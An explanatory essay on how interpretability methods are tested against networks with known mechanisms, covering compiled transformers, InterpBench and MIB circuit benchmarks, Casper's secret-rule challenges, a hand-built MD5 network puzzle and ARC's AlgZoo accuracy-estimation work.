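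Knowing what task a network was trained on doesn't tell researchers which algorithm it learned. On a clock face, for example, 10 plus 3 is 1, which a person works out by adding the numbers and subtracting 12. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on this kind of arithmetic that had learned a different method, which researchers understood only afterwards. It turned each number into an angle and added the angles. On a clock, 10 and 3 are 300° and 90°, which add up to 390°, the same direction as 30°, or 1. According to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, even simple problems like this one have a surprising variety of learned solutions. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) found the same variety in thousands of networks trained on memory and decision tasks, which performed equally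 well but had very different internal workings.

Testing whether someone has found the right algorithm requires a network whose algorithm is known, or at least a hidden rule to compare their answer with.

### Programs compiled into weights

Most of these tests use transformers. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and keeps a running list of numbers for each position. Attention heads copy information between positions, and small fully connected networks, called MLPs, process each position separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to these lists, where later components can use it.

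In *Tracr* (2023), Lindner, Kramár and colleagues presented a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose basic operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do. One example program outputs, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the sequence x, a, x, x, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. An MLP can mark each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, and an attention head can then average the marks up to each position.

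The resulting network is like those in AttributionLab, except that a compiler sets the weights instead of a person. Lindner and colleagues proposed using such networks to test interpretability tools, but acknowledged that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

Compiled networks also differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they never store several signals in the same dimensions. A method could find the working parts of a compiled network by ignoring the zeros, but that wouldn't help with a trained one.

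### Networks trained to follow a chosen circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to keep the known procedure but avoid the odd weights. They started from a compiled program, assigned each step to a component of a new transformer, and trained the transformer to follow that assignment. The components and connections that carry out the procedure are called a circuit.

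The training relies on swapping values between two runs. Suppose a program adds its first two inputs and multiplies the sum by the third. For (1, 2, 3), the sum is 3 and the output is 9. For (4, 5, 6), the sum is 9. If we replace the sum in the first run with the sum from the second, the program outputs 9 × 3 = 27. The researchers make the same swap in the network component meant to hold the sum, and penalise the network unless it also outputs 27.

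The method up to this point already existed, but it allows components without an assigned role to do part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues therefore swap the values of those components too and penalise any change in the output, which should stay at 9. They trained their main networks until both kinds of swap always gave the right output on separate validation data. Of the benchmark's 86 transformers, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had described in the language model GPT-2.

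Swapping values in the finished networks confirmed that components outside the circuit hardly affected the output. But setting some of those components to zero did affect it. The training permits this because an unassigned component can add a constant that the rest of the network depends on. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely true, although researchers generally consider zeroing an unreliable test. Their ground truth is also fairly coarse, since it identifies the head or MLP responsible for each step but not how that component's weights carry it out.

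#### How circuit-finding methods score

A circuit-finding method scores every connection by importance. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection inside the true circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it. A perfect method gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5 on average.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 networks. ACDC did best. It tests each connection by replacing its value, and keeps the connection if the output changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the replacements at once, did poorly. A version of EAP that averages gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that this version is as good as ACDC, but 16 networks may be too few to show a difference.

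InterpBench also reports that the gradients in its networks were very small, possibly because the networks were trained to perfection, and suggests that this is why EAP failed. The possibility that training caused the failure weakens the paper's claim that InterpBench is a worst case, and that a method that fails on it can't be trusted on large models.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained a network to follow a known circuit for completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom handed a cup to", where the answer is "Anna". They ran the same methods on this network and on GPT-2, whose true circuit for the task is unknown, which allows a direct comparison. For GPT-2, they kept only the highest-scoring connections and measured how far the reduced network's behaviour was from the full network's, averaged over many circuit sizes. The best possible score is zero.

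| Method | AUROC, known circuit | Distance from full behaviour, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| EAP with averaged gradients (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, replacement by average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP, values from a contrasting sentence | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact replacement, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 |

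Exact replacement measures the effect that EAP approximates. It came first on GPT-2 but last on the known circuit, where reversing its ranking would have given 0.72. Mueller and colleagues say this may be because they ran this slow method on fewer examples and because it tests each connection separately. Like single-pixel occlusion, testing connections separately misses those that can substitute for each other. The known-circuit results are also noisy, since they come from one network and random scores averaged 0.44 instead of 0.5. Still, a method can evidently rank first when we judge circuits by behaviour and do badly when we know the circuit.

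The highest scores so far come from *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026), which treats a transformer as a graph of components and trains a second network to recognise which connections belong to a circuit. The network was trained on 25 transformers with known circuits. On 16 others, its median AUROC was 0.946, and half of its scores were between 0.841 and 0.980. PGExplainer, an adapted method that fits a mask to each transformer without using any true circuits, had a median of 0.950, which is too close to separate the two methods given that spread.

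Tan and colleagues designed their network to take account of interactions between connections. If δ is the change in output after a replacement, the interaction of connections 1 and 2 is

I = δ(both) − δ(1) − δ(2)

When either connection alone is enough to produce an output of 1, removing one has no effect and removing both lowers the output by 1, so I = −1. Scoring each connection separately can't capture this. But when the team cut every link that let their network compare connections, the median fell only to 0.926, so most of the network's success must come from the properties of individual connections. Some of those properties could be side effects of InterpBench's training procedure, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks of this kind.

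While preparing their data, Tan and colleagues also found that a reliable ground truth is hard to produce. Of 84 InterpBench networks, 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others, so an average over the whole collection would count some circuits many times. When they used the InterpBench procedure to train networks on 30 more programs, 21 of them failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs.

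Even a perfect AUROC shows only where the computation happens. In two challenges from 2023, the whole task was to find out what the components compute.

### A secret rule for handwritten digits

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, objected that mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly explained networks trained on tasks they had picked themselves. So Casper invented a secret rule that labels about half of the MNIST digit images 0 and the rest 1, trained a small convolutional network on those labels, and published the network without the rule. Casper and another researcher, Neel Nanda, offered to donate $750 to charity for the first solution.

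Researchers had four hints: the labels were binary, the network classified 95.58% of test images correctly, the rule could be stated in one sentence, and a picture of a handwritten 1 might help.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it at a hackathon. They worked mostly on the last hidden layer, which passes 200 features to two logits. They could read from the final weights how each feature raises or lowers the difference between the two logits.

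They first used principal component analysis to plot the 200 features in two dimensions, which kept roughly 90% of the variation. The images formed a V, with those the network labelled 0 at the corner and those it labelled 1 along the two arms. This suggested that the rule assigned 0 to one kind of image and 1 to two kinds.

To find out what the arms meant, they generated the input that most strongly activates each of the 200 features. Many of these pictures looked like a 1 or the negative of a 1, and the two kinds belonged to different arms. When they added the picture from the hint to the plot, it fell at the far end of one arm. The most extreme digit on the other arm was a 0, which didn't help them, but the negative of the hint picture fitted that arm perfectly.

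Trial and error gave them the formula. Let x_i be the pixels of the image, from 0 to 255, and c_i the pixels of the hint picture, from 0 to 1. The score is

s = Σ_i x_i · (c_i − ½)

and the label is 0 if s is between −17,305 and −7,762, and 1 otherwise. In words, images that are clearly similar to the reference 1 or to its negative get a 1, and those in the middle band get a 0. Casper confirmed the solution.

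The formula agrees with 96.2% of the network's labels. Perhaps no simple rule could match the network more closely, because the network gets more than 4% of test labels wrong.

"Similar" only loosely describes what the formula measures. The score equals the overlap with the 1 minus half the image's total brightness, so a blank image scores 0 and gets the label 1 without resembling anything. Any image whose pixel values add up to less than 15,524 also gets a 1. An image counts as close to the negative only if its total is above 34,610, so it must be a thick digit with much of its ink away from the stroke of the 1. That probably explains why the most extreme digit on that arm was a 0.

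#### Checking the mechanism

Agreement on labels doesn't prove that the network works this way inside. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn proposed that 48 of the 200 features detect the 1, another 31 detect its negative, and the remaining 121 do nothing. In their account, every active feature pushes towards label 1, and label 0 is the default when none of them responds.

Their first test, setting features to zero, did not work. The detectors for the negative normally have values below zero when they detect nothing, so setting them to zero counted as a detection and turned almost every label into a 1. They then set features to their lowest observed value. Switching off the detectors for the negative this way reduced accuracy to chance on images close to the negative but barely changed it on images close to the 1. Switching off the other group had the opposite effect.

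The researchers also ran a stricter test called causal scrubbing. It replaces each feature's value with its value for another image that the explanation treats as equivalent. For example, a detector that should be inactive gets its value from another image for which it should also be inactive. If the explanation leaves out something important, these replacements should change many labels. About 93% to 94% of the labels stayed the same.

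They reported that the plot of the principal components and the generated pictures were the most useful tools, and that the interventions corrected small misunderstandings. The hint picture also helped them a lot, because it is the template that the rule uses, which they would otherwise have had to reconstruct from the generated pictures. Their explanation begins at the 200 features, so the convolutional layers that produce them remain unexplained, as in the two-feature classifiers of photographs.

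### A rule that the network never learned

Casper's other challenge used a one-layer transformer. The input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 112, and a secret rule gives each of the 12,769 pairs a label of 0 or 1. The transformer trained on half of the pairs and labelled 97.27% of the rest correctly. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023), Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explain how the transformer labels the pairs, but they don't state the rule.

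They found that attention contributed little. When they fixed every attention head to its average pattern, the transformer still labelled 92.7% of all pairs correctly, against 98.6% normally. In this simplified version, each of the two numbers A and B looks up a value in a stored list, and the transformer adds the values:

α = a(A) + a′(B), β = b(A) + b′(B)

The label is 1 if both α and β are above their thresholds. Four lists of 114 entries each were enough to reproduce at least 91.5% of the labels. The full transformer still labelled 94.1% of the pairs correctly when everything in it that this explanation treats as irrelevant was scrambled.

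The secret rule produces shapes with straight and curved edges when plotted on a grid of all pairs. According to Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, the transformer had memorised these shapes in compressed form and filled in the gaps between its training examples. They argued that nobody could recover the rule from the weights because the weights don't contain it.

Casper accepted this as a solution, with reservations. Casper saw it as a counterexample to the idea that networks internally run neat programs, and as a warning that even an excellent account of a network may teach us little about the subject it was trained on. Casper also wanted to know why the errors cluster along the curved edges, which the solution doesn't explain.

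A researcher who separately analyzed the same transformer in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2* at first thought the solution might be mostly wrong and remained unsure whether parts of it were. The same researcher had been extremely confident in the digit solution after reading one paragraph of the summary. A secret rule can settle such a dispute only if the network has learned it. For the transformer, Casper could check an answer about the rule but had no ground truth for the mechanism.

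### A hash function made of ReLUs

Engineers at the trading firm Jane Street built a neural network by hand, so they knew its mechanism, and published it as a puzzle with all the weights. The network takes a short text and outputs 0 for almost every input. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* follows one solver, a university student named Alex, who had to work out what the network did and make it output something other than 0.

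All the weights were whole numbers, so Alex knew at once that nobody had trained the network. The last two layers were readable. For each of 16 numbers v, they compute

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

where x is a target stored in the biases. For whole numbers, this is 1 if v = x and 0 otherwise, which makes it another version of AttributionLab's recogniser. The final layer adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is 1 only if all 16 numbers match.

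The roughly 2,500 linear layers were much harder. Alex turned the network into a system of equations and ran a solver, which never finished. Alex then merged units that only passed a value along, which reduced about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. Next, Alex worked out the largest value each unit could take. Many could only be 0 or 1, so the problem could be restated as true-or-false variables for a logic solver. After a day, 20,000 variables were left, and the number had stopped falling.

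Alex then reasoned that the designers must have wanted a puzzle that brute calculation couldn't crack, which suggested a hash function. A hash function scrambles a text into a fixed-length code and is very hard to reverse. The layer widths repeated 32 times in blocks of 48. Alex fed the network some texts, compared its second-to-last layer with the output of common hash functions, and found that MD5 matched.

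Even then, Alex didn't know which text would produce the target code. The puzzle's description hinted that the answer was two English words, so Alex could try pairs of words until one matched. A list of the 10,000 most common words, which gives 100 million pairs, didn't contain the answer, but a longer list did. Someone can therefore know a network's algorithm completely and still have to search for the input that triggers a particular output.

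The network also did not compute MD5 exactly, because it stored the length wrongly for texts of 256 bits or more. A length of 384 should become the bytes 128, 1, 0 and 0, because 384 = 128 + 1 × 256, but the network stored 384, 0, 0 and 0. Alex spent two days tracing the fault, hoping it was the key to the puzzle. Jane Street replied that it was an accident, so its engineers had been wrong about what the network did with long texts even though they had set every weight themselves.

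Alex's decisive step was to guess what a human designer would find interesting, then look for a match among known hash functions. Neither approach helps much with a trained network, because it has no designer and may use a procedure that nobody has named.

### Tiny trained networks that resist explanation

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of extremely small networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but has so far failed to understand one with 432.

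ARC has concentrated on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read one number x_t at a time and update a list of d hidden values:

h_{t+1} = ReLU(W·h_t + u·x_t)

After the network reads the last number, a final layer turns the hidden values into one logit per position. For a sequence of n numbers, the network has d² + d + nd parameters, so d = 16 and n = 10 gives 256 + 16 + 160 = 432.

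ARC could write a perfect solution by hand for two numbers and two hidden values. The first hidden value receives +x_t and the second −x_t, and each also receives the other's previous value minus its own. For the sequence 3, 5, the hidden values are (3, 0) after the first number and (2, 0) after the second. The logits are the differences between the hidden values, 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. The trained version, which has ten parameters, does nearly the same but gets about one in 13,000 sequences wrong.

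#### What counts as a complete explanation

ARC judges an explanation by whether someone can use it to calculate the network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on examples, rather than by whether it satisfies a person. The 432-parameter network is 95.3% accurate. Random guessing among ten positions would be right 10% of the time, so 10% is a valid but very crude estimate of the network's accuracy.

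Under the practical version of the standard, the calculation's average squared error should be no larger than that of running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. For the ten-parameter network, a handful of operations gives the error rate to within 1 in 13,000. Sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to match that accuracy.

The stricter version measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing as predicted. An explanation is complete if its total surprise is no greater than the amount of optimisation used to choose the network, and otherwise it leaves coincidences unexplained.

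In the ten-parameter network, the difference between the two logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different positive coefficients in each of six wedges of the plane. ARC's explanation requires 14 facts about the signs and sizes of the weights, which take 14 bits. In four wedges, it also requires knowing which coefficient is larger, which adds 4 bits. In the other two, the coefficients have to be equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, which adds 11 bits per wedge, for a total of 40 bits. ARC considers the explanation complete because training plausibly had to do about that much work to make those coefficients agree.

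This standard rules out explaining a ReLU network by simply listing every region in which it is linear. Such a list can explain a small network, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the list for a larger network would soon contain far more bits than the weights.

#### Where the explanations stop

The 32-parameter network finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Even for a network this small, a complete list of regions would be too long, so ARC used approximate symmetries to treat many regions together. The resulting estimate is about as efficient as sampling.

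In the 432-parameter network, ARC could decode some of the 16 hidden values. Two of them add up to the largest number so far. At each step, one becomes the sum of both, and the other becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or 0 if it doesn't. For 3, 7, 5, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 4) to (7, 0), which sums to 3, 7 and 7. A third hidden value tracks how far the latest number falls short of the largest so far, and two more track the same shortfall with one recent input left out of the maximum. Leaving inputs out helps find the position of the largest number and the size of the second-largest. For 3, 7, 5, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 7, 5 and 7, so the maximum drops to the second-largest number only when the largest is left out.

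ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network with 22 hidden values and 99% accuracy, better than the trained one. But it couldn't match most of the trained network's hidden values to those in its own design. Most of the other 11 hidden values are more densely connected, and the approximations become less accurate as the hidden values become more complex. So ARC has a good algorithm for the task and evidence that the trained network uses part of it, but no adequate estimate of that network's accuracy. It has posed finding such an estimate as an open challenge.

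Several readers contributed partial results. One found that four of the hidden values closely follow a combination of the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that removing almost any hidden value badly damages accuracy, and that the hidden values move along a spiral whose angle encodes the position. ARC asked whether this could be used to estimate accuracy, and pointed out that the correlations would have to be derived from the weights instead of observed. That reader then showed that the network reduces to linear steps once we know which ReLUs are active, but this still doesn't provide an estimate of accuracy.

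The digit solution would not meet ARC's standard either. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's formula predicts most of the network's labels, but they tested it by running the network on images. ARC's approach also needs an input distribution that someone can write down, such as a normal distribution, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of handwritten digits or photographs.

#### Progress on untrained networks

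ARC has since beaten sampling on much larger networks, but only on untrained ones. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a network with random weights over normally distributed inputs, without running the network. They describe the distribution of values in each layer by its averages, correlations and some measures of how far it departs from a normal distribution, and work out how each layer changes that description.

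If the input to a single ReLU is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output can be calculated exactly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth with n units per layer, their best method can be faster than sampling by a factor of n when the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked with ReLUs. With four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

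The method works because the values inside a wide random network are close to normally distributed. Training creates specific departures from that pattern, and the method can't determine which ones to track. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, tracking the changes made by training, to be much more difficult. When ARC later announced a public contest on random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes, it still described the problem for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".
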